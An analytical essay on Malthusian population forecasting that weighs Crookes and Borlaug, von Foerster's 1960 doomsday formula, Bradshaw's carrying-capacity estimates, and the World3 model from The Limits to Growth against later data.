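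Devereaux objects to people who use the "trap" to argue that institutions never mattered. When he writes that ordinary people lived better under Rome than in some other ancient states, readers reply that better conditions would only have produced more people who were just as miserable. Devereaux responds on ACOUP that world population grew more or less continuously after farming began, so societies were usually still climbing towards their limits. Plagues did reduce populations, but he doubts that the Black Death would have killed a much smaller share of Europeans if there had been 10 or 15 percent fewer of them.

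He also points to comforts that grain wages don't measure. A peasant may eat 3,000 calories a day in a thatched mud hut, or in a house with a tiled roof, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct. When the land can't employ more farmers, the extra people can make such things, and late medieval peasants seem to have owned more than their ancestors.

The point about comforts seems right as far as archaeologists can confirm it. The point about continuous growth is weaker, since a Malthusian population also grows whenever technology improves. Only a lasting rise in income would count against the model. England's three and a half centuries without productivity growth also weaken Devereaux's view that new techniques generally arrived before a society hit its ceiling, though the English evidence supports him on speed.

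The model's fit to historical data supports a warning about the present less than it appears to. The model worked, though slowly, in places where land supplied nearly all the energy and richer families had more surviving children. The English record deserves serious attention in countries where both conditions still hold, but few such countries remain.

### Did the alarm bring the remedy?

A self-defeating forecast is a prediction that fails because people acted on it. If an engineer warns that a bridge will fall and the city repairs it, nobody faults the engineer when the bridge stays up. Defenders of Malthusian warnings say that some of the famous failed predictions were self-defeating in this way. Anyone can say the same about any disaster that didn't happen, so it helps to ask who produced the remedy, when they started, and whether they were responding to the alarm.

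The defenders' best example is the chemist William Crookes. In 1898, as president of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, he warned that the wheat-eating nations would run short of bread by the early 1930s. He used Malthus's two variables, a growing number of bread-eaters and a stock of wheat land that farmers had nearly used up. But he added a third, the yield per acre, and explained how to raise it. Wheat needs nitrogen in a form its roots can absorb. Farmers were buying it as nitrate from deposits in Chile, which would not last long if wheat growers everywhere used them. Air is nearly four fifths nitrogen, so Crookes asked chemists to find a cheap way to "fix" it, or turn it into compounds plants can use. He suggested an electric arc powered by waterfalls such as Niagara.

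Within fifteen years, chemists could make fertilizer using nitrogen from the air. Fritz Haber demonstrated a practical way of making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen in 1909, and Carl Bosch's engineers at the German company BASF had a factory running by 1913. By common estimates, nearly half of humanity now eats food grown with nitrogen from this process.

It is harder to show that the speech caused the work. Two other German chemists, Adolph Frank and Nikodem Caro, were already developing a different process in 1895, three years before the speech. Haber began measuring how ammonia forms in 1904, after a firm in Vienna consulted him. Germany imported large amounts of Chilean nitrate and needed it for explosives as well as crops, so a German company already had reason to look for a substitute. The Norwegian factory that began fixing nitrogen with an electric arc and hydroelectric power in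 1905 comes closest to what Crookes had asked for, but Haber's method was soon cheaper. The speech made the problem famous and may have brought in talent and money sooner, but it was clear without the speech that fixed nitrogen would sell.

Synthetic nitrogen also can't explain why the forecast failed. In the early 1930s the world had a glut of wheat and very low prices, but American farmers harvested little more wheat per acre in 1930 than in 1900 and used hardly any factory-made fertiliser on it. The glut came from farmers in Canada, Australia, Argentina and the United States ploughing up far more grassland than Crookes thought available. His date was wrong for the usual reason, which is that the forecaster underestimated a resource. His request to the chemists was still good advice, because later generations did need the nitrogen.

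Norman Borlaug's wheat is a worse example for defenders of Malthusian warnings. In 1944 Borlaug, an American plant breeder, joined a programme that the Rockefeller Foundation ran with the Mexican government. He first worked on stem rust, a fungus that was ruining Mexican harvests. He bred two generations a year by moving seed between two sites with different altitudes and day lengths, which also happened to produce wheat that would grow in many climates. In the 1950s he crossed it with a short-stemmed Japanese wheat, because tall plants fell over when given enough fertiliser for a heavy crop. Mexican farmers had the short varieties from 1962. India bought 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. The spread of these wheats and of new rice varieties became known as the Green Revolution.

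*The Population Bomb* came out in 1968, when the foreign seed was already in Indian fields, so Ehrlich's warning can't have put it there. Earlier Malthusian worries deserve some credit for its spread. In the 1950s, American foundations and officials supported farm research in Asia partly because they feared that hungry and growing populations would turn to communism. But the actual food shortage mattered at least as much as any forecast, because it gave India's government a more immediate reason to gamble on the seed. The monsoon failed in 1965 and again in 1966, and the United States was releasing food aid a little at a time to press for changes in farm policy.

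Crookes described the missing input and appealed to the people who might supply it, whereas Ehrlich wrote that the famines would come regardless of any crash programme, which gave plant breeders no reason to start one.

### A danger that is only late

Borlaug himself thought the danger remained. In his 1970 Nobel lecture he said that the new wheat had provided a breathing space of perhaps three decades, and that population growth had to slow in the meantime. Many people who still take Malthus seriously hold some version of this view, arguing that modern farming and industry have delayed the crisis by using up resources that nature can't replace.

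Scientific American's *Are Malthus's Predicted 1798 Food Shortages Coming True?* (2008) gives the economic form of the argument. Better technology often gets more out of the same inputs, but it has also helped people dig deeper mines, drag larger nets and drain rivers and aquifers faster. Part of what national accounts record as income is therefore the sale of natural assets. On this view, the coal that freed England from its dependence on land was a loan. Population Connection (2026) quotes Ehrlich making the same comparison about the population problem: "we just financed it with a credit card issued by the ..."

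In *Malthus Revisited*, Avery (2020) expects Green Revolution farming to end with the fossil fuel era, and says that this, together with climate change and population growth, may bring a famine of unprecedented size by the middle of the century. The weak step is the inference that fertiliser production must end with fossil fuels. The Haber process needs hydrogen, which factories mostly get from natural gas but can also get by splitting water with electricity. A Norwegian plant was doing this with hydroelectric power by the end of the 1920s. Avery's book also has a section headed "Renewables are now much cheaper than fossil fuels!"

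Devereaux responds to such worries by arguing that farmers can already grow enough for the 10.5 billion people expected when the population peaks later this century. He thinks each of them will probably have more energy available than people have today. This is a good answer to anyone who expects food to run out simply because there are more people, but a poor one to the doubt that today's harvests can continue, for example where farmers pump groundwater faster than rain refills it. Resolving that doubt requires measurements of particular aquifers, soils and fisheries.

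Some researchers have nevertheless tried to reduce the whole problem to one number, the carrying capacity. In *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), including Ehrlich, estimate the sustainable population at about 2.5 billion, less than a third of the people now alive. Flinders University's *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point* (2026) lists Population Matters, a British charity that campaigns on population, among the project's supporters. Ehrlich's involvement and the charity's support don't make the estimate wrong, but the method behind it deserves a close look.

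Bradshaw and colleagues plotted the yearly growth rate of world population against its size since 1800. Until 1949 the growth rate rose as the population got larger. Since 1962 it has fallen almost linearly as the population has grown. If that trend continues, growth will reach zero between 2067 and 2076, at a population of 11.7 to 12.4 billion. This is Verhulst's S-curve again, with the ceiling at the point where growth stops. Bradshaw and colleagues think people can reach that number only by running down stocks such as fossil fuels, so they don't claim that the Earth could support so many for long.

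The 2.5 billion figure is the size of the population when growth was fastest between 1800 and 1949, or roughly the number of people alive at the end of the 1940s. It isn't based on any measurement of soil, water or forest. Growth was faster still in the 1950s and 1960s, when antibiotics and vaccines were cutting death rates quickly, so the rule would give more than three billion if the period ran up to the actual peak. It is hard to see why the population at the moment of fastest growth should be the number of people the planet can sustain.

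In *Reply to comment on 'Global human population has surpassed Earth's sustainable carrying capacity'*, Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026) respond to P. J. Haubrock's objection that population growth slows as societies develop, whether or not resources are short. They argue that development alone doesn't lower birth rates. The Indian state of Kerala had modest incomes but only about 1.8 births per woman by 1991, a low rate that researchers credit to schooling, public health and the position of women. Saudi Arabia, much richer, averaged about 5.8 between 1980 and 2000. This is a fair point about income, but it helps Haubrock's case, because if schools and clinics slowed growth in Kerala, then slowing growth is not a sign that the planet is full. Bradshaw and colleagues answer that limits can work through institutions and the cost of raising children, without famine. That definition is so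 wide that a couple who simply prefer two children would count as evidence of a limit.

Their second line of evidence is the ecological footprint, an estimate of how many Earths people would need to regenerate what they use, currently about 1.7. The number of excess people depends on what share of the Earth's yearly regeneration people may take and how much should be left to other species. Bradshaw and colleagues give the excess for several shares. The last column and the row for the whole Earth follow by division, assuming 8.2 billion people at today's average consumption.

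| Share of the Earth's regeneration that people may use | Today's population as a multiple of the sustainable one | Sustainable population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 60 percent | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 70 percent | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 100 percent | 1.7 | 4.8 |

Bradshaw and colleagues say the choice of share does not matter, because every share below 100 percent gives a population well under today's. But the conclusion depends on technology. Roughly 60 percent of the footprint is the forest that people would need to absorb their carbon dioxide. If the same 8.2 billion people got their energy without emitting carbon, they would need about 0.7 of an Earth, and the excess would disappear in every row except the first two.

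Older estimates vary far more. The earliest well-known one, made by the Dutch microscopist Antoni van Leeuwenhoek in 1679, was 13.4 billion. When Joel Cohen collected the published figures in the 1990s, they ran from under one billion to over a trillion. The estimates rest on different assumptions about how much each person consumes and what farmers and engineers can do. If supplies stay the same, doubling consumption per person halves the estimate. Estimators also differ on whether to count oil and ancient groundwater or only what nature replaces, and on whether to look for the largest number of people who could survive or the number who could live well. Bradshaw and colleagues agree that a "sustainable" carrying capacity involves value judgements, since it depends on what people regard as an acceptable life and an acceptable risk to the environment.

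The environmental danger is real even though the estimates vary widely. Carbon dioxide is building up in the atmosphere, and more people mean more of it. Bradshaw and colleagues cite research finding that emissions rise almost in proportion to population, other things equal. On that evidence, a population 5 percent smaller than expected in 2050 would cut emissions that year by about 5 percent. Governments can cut emissions per person much faster than they can change the size of the population.

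## The 1960 formula that put infinite population in November 2026

Verhulst's S-curve and the one that Bradshaw and colleagues fitted both assume that growth slows as population rises. In November 1960, researchers at the University of Illinois published a curve that assumes growth speeds up instead. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) wrote in *Doomsday* that population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. That date passed last month, when the world had about 8.3 billion people (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

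### How a growth rule produces a date

A population of N people with growth rate a rises by a × N each year. When a is constant, growth is exponential and N never becomes infinite. Verhulst made a fall as N rises. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted that this suits fruit flies in a milk bottle, which can only compete with each other. But people can communicate and form coalitions, so the authors treated humanity as a single player in a game against nature, one that gets stronger as it gains members. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population:

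a = a₀ × N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants to estimate from the data. If k is 1, the growth rate is proportional to population, so twice as many people grow at twice the rate. The yearly increase is then a₀ × N², which means that 1/N falls by the same amount every year. A quantity that does this reaches zero on a definite date, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. This is hyperbolic growth. For other values of k the same thing happens to N^(−1/k). If τ (tau) is the number of years left until that date, the solution is

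N = K / τ^k

where K is another constant, equal to (k/a₀)^k. The growth rate at any moment is k/τ.

When k is 1, every doubling uses up half of the time that is left. Suppose K is 179 billion. The population is one billion when 179 years remain. It reaches two billion about 90 years later, four billion 45 years after that, and eight billion after another 22. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 179 years. (The paper puts the doubling time at 0.445 of the time left, apparently a slip, since its own equation gives 0.503.)

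### The fit to two thousand years

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed to be copied from one another. They chose the constants that minimized the squared errors, leaving out 1958, and got K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.990 and a date of 2026.87. The typical error was about 7 percent.

November 13 is the 317th day of the year, or 0.87 of the way through it. It was also von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that "it was a joke" and that the margin of error was five and a half years either way. The formula's date could therefore fall as late as 2032, but even with that date the formula would put more than 30 billion people on Earth today.

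To show that the result was robust, the authors calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the evidence of their own times. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. In 1960 the authors needed to extend the record by "only 4 percent", so they thought they could predict doomsday to within about ten years.

The 4 percent figure is misleading because it measures the extrapolation in years. By the formula, population had doubled about five times between the year 1 and 1960, and it would double another five times by 2024. Measured in doublings, the extrapolation was as long as the record itself, and it covered population sizes and growth rates that nobody had observed. Charlemagne and Napoleon would have forecast well only because the same process continued for centuries after them.

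The early part of the record is also weaker than the 7 percent suggests. For the year 1, the formula gives about 95 million people, while most estimates in use today lie between 150 and 300 million. Guinnane's complaint about the population atlas applies here too, since the curve can't be more reliable than the guesses it was fitted to.

### What happened after 1960

The United Nations marked the birth of the five billionth person in July 1987 and of the six billionth in October 1999. The figure for 2005 comes from Dahl's *Population Equation* (2005). The formula's values follow from the constants above.

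| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate the formula requires (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 2005 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14 |

For more than thirty years, the real population was larger than the formula predicted. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The formula's prediction overtook the real population at about that time, and the gap has grown ever since.

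The formula has a better record than most forecasts of a population ceiling. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* describes how Pearl and others predicted one maximum after another for world population, and how population passed each of them without pause. For a generation after 1960, the formula, though absurd, gave better forecasts than the more sensible S-curves.

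Population growth had stopped following the formula well before 1994. According to *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018), an estimate from around 1972 put the world at 3.7 billion people, with 74 million more each year. That is 2 percent growth, slightly more than the formula's 1.8 percent for that year. By the late 1970s the actual rate was below the formula's, and by 1987 it was about 1.8 percent, compared with the formula's 2.5. Population still stayed above the curve for years because rapid growth in the 1950s and 1960s had put it ahead.

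This explains why writers disagree about when the formula failed. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, says it was right until the 1990s, which is true of total population. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports a growing divergence from the late 1970s, which is true of the growth rate. Anyone watching only total population would have learned of the mechanism's failure about fifteen years late.

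Couples began having fewer children, although they could afford to raise more. Some people had expected this. In November 1960 a housewife in Nova Scotia read about the formula in *Time* and wrote to von Foerster. MacEachern found her letter in his archive (*Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, 2026). If women could have only the children they wanted, she wrote, "our problem of over population would soon be regulated". Von Foerster replied that he agreed with everything she said. She had identified the cause that the formula left out and the direction of its effect, which most critics of the formula did not do.

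### Why a good fit did not settle the matter

Other curves would have fitted the same record. *End of the world in 2026?*, a post on a physics blog, suggests trying a date near 2100 with k at 1.17, which also matches the data reasonably well. A sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, multiplies the growth rule by a version of Verhulst's braking factor, 1 − (N/M)^μ, where M is the maximum population and μ sets how suddenly growth slows. If M is 10 billion and μ is 2, this factor cuts the growth rate by 1 percent at one billion people and by 8 percent at 2.8 billion. Nobody could have detected that in the population estimates of 1960, so nobody could have told from the long record whether population would become infinite or level off at 10 billion.

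Because its constants could be refitted, the formula also stayed in use after the original version had failed. A physicist who had found the same pattern independently wrote in *Hominid evolution* (2010) that no significant deviation from it was yet clearly observable. The 1960 constants gave almost 11 billion people for that year, but there were about 7 billion. The physicist saw no deviation because he had moved the date of infinite population later.

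*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) moves the date to 2030 and says that growth no longer follows the old curve. It predicts that world population will peak and then fall after 2030, instead of becoming infinite. The trend line of Bradshaw and colleagues has growth reaching zero almost forty years later. Like the 1960 forecast, the 2030 forecast comes from a curve that has closely fitted past data, and it will be easy to check.

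### Malthus in reverse

Malthus argued that extra people eventually slow population growth because there is less food for each person, whereas in the 1960 paper they speed it up by cooperating and inventing. Von Foerster and colleagues agreed with the optimists of their day about food, since humanity had always found the technology to feed itself. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death."

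They meant this as an argument for population control. Because people now shape their own surroundings, they said, nobody needs to wait for famine to limit population. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. At 1960 death rates, this would mean cutting the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. They listed heavy taxes on larger families and space travel among the suggestions then in circulation, and regretted only that nobody could give the space travellers a permit to return to Earth.

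Shendruk reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. The change the paper called for has therefore happened. Cohen says people chose it, a possibility he thinks von Foerster did not allow for. It would be a stretch to call the formula a self-defeating forecast, because birth rates fell in most countries for reasons unrelated to the article in *Science*.

People who knew von Foerster or reported on him at the time doubted that he meant the date literally. TIME expressed this doubt in 1960 and noted that he had three children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and describes it as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that past data can't predict a complex system, because the system adapts. MacEachern, who has read the archive, finds his intention harder to determine. The paper's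 subtitle contains an "if", which makes the date a projection. But its sentence about predicting doomsday to within ten years has no "if", and von Foerster defended the formula in print without any sign that he was joking.

The defence of the formula ran for years in the letters pages of *Science*. MacEachern reports that the journal once sent von Foerster a letter it planned to print, and he wrote a withering rebuttal before learning that the letter was a joke. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby lists the main contributions in *Papers on World Population*. In 1962 von Foerster and colleagues wrote about "projections" versus "forecasts". In 1975 James Serrin asked whether doomsday was on target, and in 1987 Umpleby reported that world population was "still ahead of schedule". Demographers generally forecast from births and deaths, but the formula's defenders, mostly natural scientists,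 thought this method left out people's ability to increase their own resources.

Umpleby was right about the total in 1987, but by then population had been growing more slowly than the formula predicted for about a decade. Demographers' usual method would have shown the slowdown sooner, because it starts from births.

### From people to output, and to AI

Kremer later gave von Foerster's rule an economic explanation that relies partly on the Malthusian trap. In the worked example with square roots, doubling technology A eventually raised the population from 100 to 400, so in the long run population grows at twice the rate of technology. If technology also improves at a rate proportional to the number of possible inventors, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which is the 1960 rule with k equal to 1. In the trap, each invention leads to more people, who then produce more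 inventions. This loop breaks when higher incomes no longer lead parents to have more children.

Kremer also tested the mechanism itself, which fitting a curve can't do. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off several populations from one another. By about 1500, the Old World, with the most land and people, was the most densely settled, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The theory predicts this order, but a larger land mass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and a handful of regions is too few to separate the two explanations.

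*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that world economic output from the year 1 to 1973 fits an even steeper hyperbola than population does. This adds only a little independent evidence, because economists mostly estimate output in early centuries by multiplying a guessed population by an assumed income per person.

In *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) plotted how long the world economy took to double at different times in history. The doubling times shrank along a fairly straight line that pointed to infinite output in the early 21st century, but around 1960 they stopped shrinking. Alexander argues that this happened because output growth depended on new technology, new technology depended on people, and population was no longer growing hyperbolically. He adds that machines partly replaced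 the missing workers but could not invent things. He credits most of the good ideas in the post to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

A reader objected that Alexander had measured time as years before 2020, an arbitrary choice that spreads out the most recent points. If time is counted back from 2050 or 2100 instead, a straight line passes close to all of them. Alexander replied with a version plotted against the size of the economy, which avoids that choice and has the same bend. The bend therefore seems real, but Alexander dates it too early for population, which in the early 1970s was still growing faster than the formula predicted. According to another reader's comment, David Roodman's follow-up, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fits past growth with a model that includes random shocks and also finds a slowdown after about 1960.

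Alexander then asks what could restart the old pattern. Before the break, more money meant more food, more people and so more researchers. Rich societies no longer turn money into researchers this way, but AI might let them do it again. If money can buy AI systems that do research, their discoveries raise output, and the extra output pays for more AI systems. This would restore the feedback loop even if the systems were not much cleverer than people, and they could be added faster than people, who take twenty years to grow up. We can't tell from population data how much research AI can already do.

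Such a loop would give hyperbolic growth only if the growth rate kept rising as the economy got larger. It might not, because good ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and experiments take time however many researchers there are. Suppose the economy takes 20 years to double. If the growth rate doubles each time output does, as in the 1960 rule with k at 1, output becomes infinite on paper after 40 years. If the growth rate rises by only 7 percent with each doubling, that takes about 300 years. If it doesn't rise at all, growth is exponential. Alexander expected some other bottleneck to appear eventually, but thought things "could get very strange before that happens".

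## The Limits to Growth and models with more variables

The 1960 formula failed because it left out couples' choices about family size, and critics of other Malthusian models also complain of missing causes. One remedy is to add them. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried this in the early 1970s with World3, a computer model of the world economy. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) explained the model to general readers and sold about 10 million copies.

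The Club of Rome, an informal group of industrialists, officials and scientists, sponsored *The Limits to Growth*. In 1970 the MIT engineer Jay Forrester attended one of the group's meetings and sketched a world model on the flight home. He had earlier developed system dynamics, a way of simulating feedback loops, to study hiring and layoffs in companies. Forrester published World2 in 1971, and his former student Dennis Meadows led the team that built World3. More, in *Limits of Limits to Growth*, quotes Forrester's opinion that the Malthusian thesis "has been true and at work at all times", so the new method started from a Malthusian idea.

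### How World3 works

A system dynamics model consists of stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, such as the number of people alive, and flows such as births and deaths change it. At every step the computer calculates

new stock = old stock + time step × (inflow − outflow)

World3 has five main quantities: population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, pollution and nonrenewable resources such as ores and fuels. Nothing replenishes the resource stock, so it can only fall.

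The flows depend on the stocks, which creates feedback loops. Two loops drive growth. More people have more babies, and more factories produce more goods, including new factories. Other loops hold growth back. For example, less food per person raises the death rate. World3 also includes two responses that Ehrlich ignored or dismissed. When food runs short, investment moves into farming, and when industrial output per person rises, couples want fewer children, though this takes a generation or two.

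In the main run of *The Limits to Growth*, a loop between factories and mines ends growth. As factories use up ores and fuels, miners move to poorer deposits, where each tonne takes more machinery to extract. That machinery can't make other goods, so output falls and leaves less to invest, while old machines keep wearing out. Suppose a country has 100 units of capital, and each unit outside mining produces a third of a unit of goods a year. Companies invest 30 percent of those goods, and machines last 14 years.

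| Share of capital in mining | Goods produced | Investment | Machines worn out | Change in capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 31.7 | 9.5 | 7.1 | +2.4 |
| 20 percent | 26.7 | 8.0 | 7.1 | +0.9 |
| 30 percent | 23.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | −0.1 |
| 50 percent | 16.7 | 5.0 | 7.1 | −2.1 |

The economy still grows, but more slowly, until the share reaches nearly 30 percent. Above that level the economy shrinks, and the farms and hospitals that depend on industry for fertiliser and equipment decline with it.

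World3 produces overshoot, in which a quantity rises above the level it can sustain and then falls back, because many effects are delayed. Children take about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, so a population can keep growing for as long as seventy years after couples start having only two children. Some pollutants take twenty years to make people ill. Meadows and colleagues compare this to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, which is safe only at low speed. If pollution grows by 5 percent a year and people notice the harm twenty years after it passes the safe level, it will have reached 2.7 times that level. At 1 percent a year, it would have reached only 1.2 times.

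### The standard run and the attempts to escape it

The "standard run" assumes no great change in human values or in the way the world economy had worked since 1900. Population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, when about 95 percent of the resources are still in the ground. After that, resources fall quickly. Industry declines first and causes food and services to decline too, while population keeps rising for a time before hunger and poor health care raise the death rate.

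Meadows and colleagues assumed enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, which they considered optimistic. But if use grows by 4 percent a year, a 250-year supply lasts only 61 years, and a supply twice as large lasts 78. They then tried a series of improvements, mostly adding each one to those before it.

| Change to the model | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None (standard run) | Resources run out |
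| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Recycling, so that each product needs a quarter of the new resources | Pollution |
| A quarter of the pollution per product | Food shortage, once farmers have used all the land |
| Twice the yield per hectare | Pollution |
| Perfect birth control, without the higher yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later than before |
| Perfect birth control and the higher yields | Soil erosion, depletion and pollution together |

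Growth ends before 2100 in every model run in *The Limits to Growth*. But each improvement happens only once, in 1975, while industry and population keep growing exponentially. As with Malthus's harvests, a larger improvement only postpones the limit.

Holding population constant didn't prevent a collapse either, because industry kept growing until the resources ran out. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) points out that in the twelve scenarios the world avoids collapse only by stabilising population, capital and pollution together. That result partly reflects which remedies the modellers chose to try.

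Meadows and colleagues wrote that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". They wanted to learn the system's general pattern of behaviour, as someone can know that a ball thrown upwards will come down without knowing where it will land, so they left the numbers off the vertical axes of their charts. They also said the model was valid only until growth ends, because people would change their habits in a collapse.

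The same book says "with some confidence" that growth in population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century", assuming no major change in the present system. That condition makes the claim a projection, but readers had just seen one major change after another fail to prevent collapse in the model, so it can't have reassured them much. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) concludes that the model served to illustrate and explore ideas, although its makers presented it and its critics attacked it as if it made predictions.

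Meadows and colleagues also argued that politicians will always use some model, usually a vague one in their heads, and that writing a model down at least opens its assumptions to criticism. This is a good reason to publish a model, and critics did find much to criticize in theirs.

### What the critics found

The economist William Nordhaus first criticized Forrester's World2 in a 1973 paper subtitled "Measurement without Data". Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018), by the chemist Ugo Bardi, quotes the paper's main objection, that none of World2's 43 variables or the relationships between them came "from actual data or empirical studies". In one test, Nordhaus plotted birth rates in several countries against national income and found that Forrester's curve did not fit.

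Forrester replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had tested one equation while holding food, crowding and pollution fixed. When Forrester ran the complete model, birth rates changed with income roughly as they did in the data. He seems to have been right about that test. Bardi adds that Newton didn't find the law of gravity by fitting curves to data either. But astronomers could check Newton's law against planets and comets that nobody had used to derive it, and World2 had not passed a test like that.

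A group at the University of Sussex critiqued both models in *Models of Doom* (1973). Bardi notes that the group found some of the data insufficient but never said that there were no data. According to More, it concluded that the forecasts depended on a few unduly pessimistic assumptions. More also reports that when the group ran the models from 1850 to 1900, they produced collapses that never happened. More is a hostile writer. Nobody has good figures for the world's pollution or mineral reserves in 1850, so the false collapses may be due as much to the starting values as to the equations.

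Vermeulen and De Jongh (1976), in *Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model*, tested how the model responds to changes in its parameters. According to More, changing three parameters by 10 percent each in 1975 was enough to avert the population collapse. Duplessix (2021), in *Validity and Robustness of System Dynamics Global Models*, also reports that changes of 10 percent altered the model's behaviour qualitatively.

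The invented country in the mining example shows how small changes can do this. If each machine makes 10 percent less, companies invest 27 percent of output instead of 30, and machines last 12.6 years instead of 14, the yearly gain of 2.4 units with 5 percent of capital in mining becomes a loss of 0.2. Growth stops before anything is scarce, so there is no overshoot. The book recommended stopping growth, so averting a collapse in the model doesn't always refute it.

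In a later book that EncycloReader quotes, Donella Meadows, the first-named author, expressed great confidence in the model's general conclusions but called some of its parameters "pure guesses". One of the assumptions she doubted most was the fixed ratio between capital and output, the "third of a unit" in the example.

The Limits to Growth claimed in 1972 that the feedback loops matter much more than the exact numbers. Heath and colleagues (2019) partly support this. When they varied the inputs within their likely errors, population had a standard deviation of 43 percent of its average, but the trends kept their general shape. This is compatible with the 10 percent result because Vermeulen and De Jongh deliberately changed a few inputs at once, whereas random errors in many inputs partly cancel out.

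### One missing assumption

The strongest criticism came two decades later, when the team published a sequel, *Beyond the Limits*. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, replaced World3's roughly 150 equations with a single formula for output, similar to Kremer's but with capital and natural resources added. In this formula, a 1 percent increase in labour raises output by 0.6 percent, and the same increase in capital raises it by 0.2 percent, in land by 0.1 percent and in resources by 0.1 percent.

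If population grows by 1 percent a year on fixed land, and people use up 0.5 percent of the remaining resources every year, these two limits hold income per person back. Better technology offsets them if it improves by more than

0.2 × 1 percent + 0.1 × 0.5 percent = 0.25 percent a year

Technology in rich countries had historically improved by 1 to 2 percent a year. With no improvement, the same formula leads to steady decline. World3 allowed one-off improvements but no continuing progress, so Nordhaus was not surprised that every run of that kind ended badly.

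But the 0.25 percent figure assumes that labour and machines can replace land and ores indefinitely. If every product instead needs some minimum amount of a resource, that resource becomes the main limit on output as it runs down, and the required rate of progress rises towards 1.5 percent a year, the sum of population growth and depletion. That is in the middle of the historical range. Nordhaus accepted that theory could not settle the matter. He wrote that prices can show that a resource is scarce, but if nothing can replace it, even perfect markets can't prevent decline.

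The dispute over World3 therefore depends on how fast technology improves and how easily people can replace what runs out, both of which can be measured. World3's other equations add detail but provide no evidence about either.

### Comparing the scenarios with later data

American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) reports that Graham Turner compared World3's scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found a close match. The standard run, also called "business as usual", fitted best. Herrington (2022), explaining why she decided to repeat the comparison in 2020 with newer data, recalls that the data had departed a long way from the scenario in which the world stabilises itself.

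The Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* describes how Herrington compared data on population, industrial output, food, pollution and other variables with four scenarios from a later version of World3. One was business as usual, and another was the same with twice the resources, where pollution causes the collapse. In the third, new technology prevents a collapse, though its rising cost eventually brings some decline. The fourth was the stabilised world.

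The scenarios with doubled resources and with new technology matched the data most closely, and the stabilised world matched worst. Herrington concluded that growth would probably halt within a decade or so, but left open whether a collapse would follow. The standard run, which the book made famous, had fitted best in Turner's comparison but no longer did. That is to be expected if the world has more resources than the standard run assumed.

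Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, ran World3 thousands of times, varying 35 parameters to fit eight data series instead of choosing among existing scenarios. According to *What the World3 recalibration proves, and the one thing it cannot*, this cut the total error by 18 percent, from 0.3318 to 0.2719. The best-fitting version still overshoots and collapses in the coming decade.

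Their search could change World3's numbers but not its equations, so it found the best-fitting version of World3 without testing whether a different kind of model would fit better. Eight smooth curves are also weak evidence for choosing 35 numbers, since many combinations will fit them about equally well.

Some of the predicted dates of decline have already passed. Seneca Effect's *A New Calculation of Global Trends*, written by someone who takes the model seriously, says that the recalibrated curves imply a marked slump in the world economy by 2025 at the latest. The slump did not come, and world production of motor vehicles did not follow the model's industrial curve. The baseline scenario of *Beyond the Limits* did worse. As Nordhaus described it, food per person would peak in 1994 and then fall by 40 percent over three decades, and industrial output per person would start falling after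 about 2010. Both are higher today than at those dates.

Defenders can point out that Meadows and colleagues never claimed to get the timing right. But if a slump that arrives ten years late doesn't count against the model, the close matches are only weak evidence for it.

### Why a good match cannot yet confirm a collapse

All the scenarios in these comparisons start from the same history, and most show continued growth into the early twenty-first century. They differ mainly in what comes next. Herrington's two best matches, for example, have similar pasts, but one ends in collapse and the other in a modest decline. If two scenarios imply nearly the same data up to 2020, those data can't show which is right. Population estimates from before 1960 had the same weakness, since they fitted both infinite growth and a ceiling of 10 billion.

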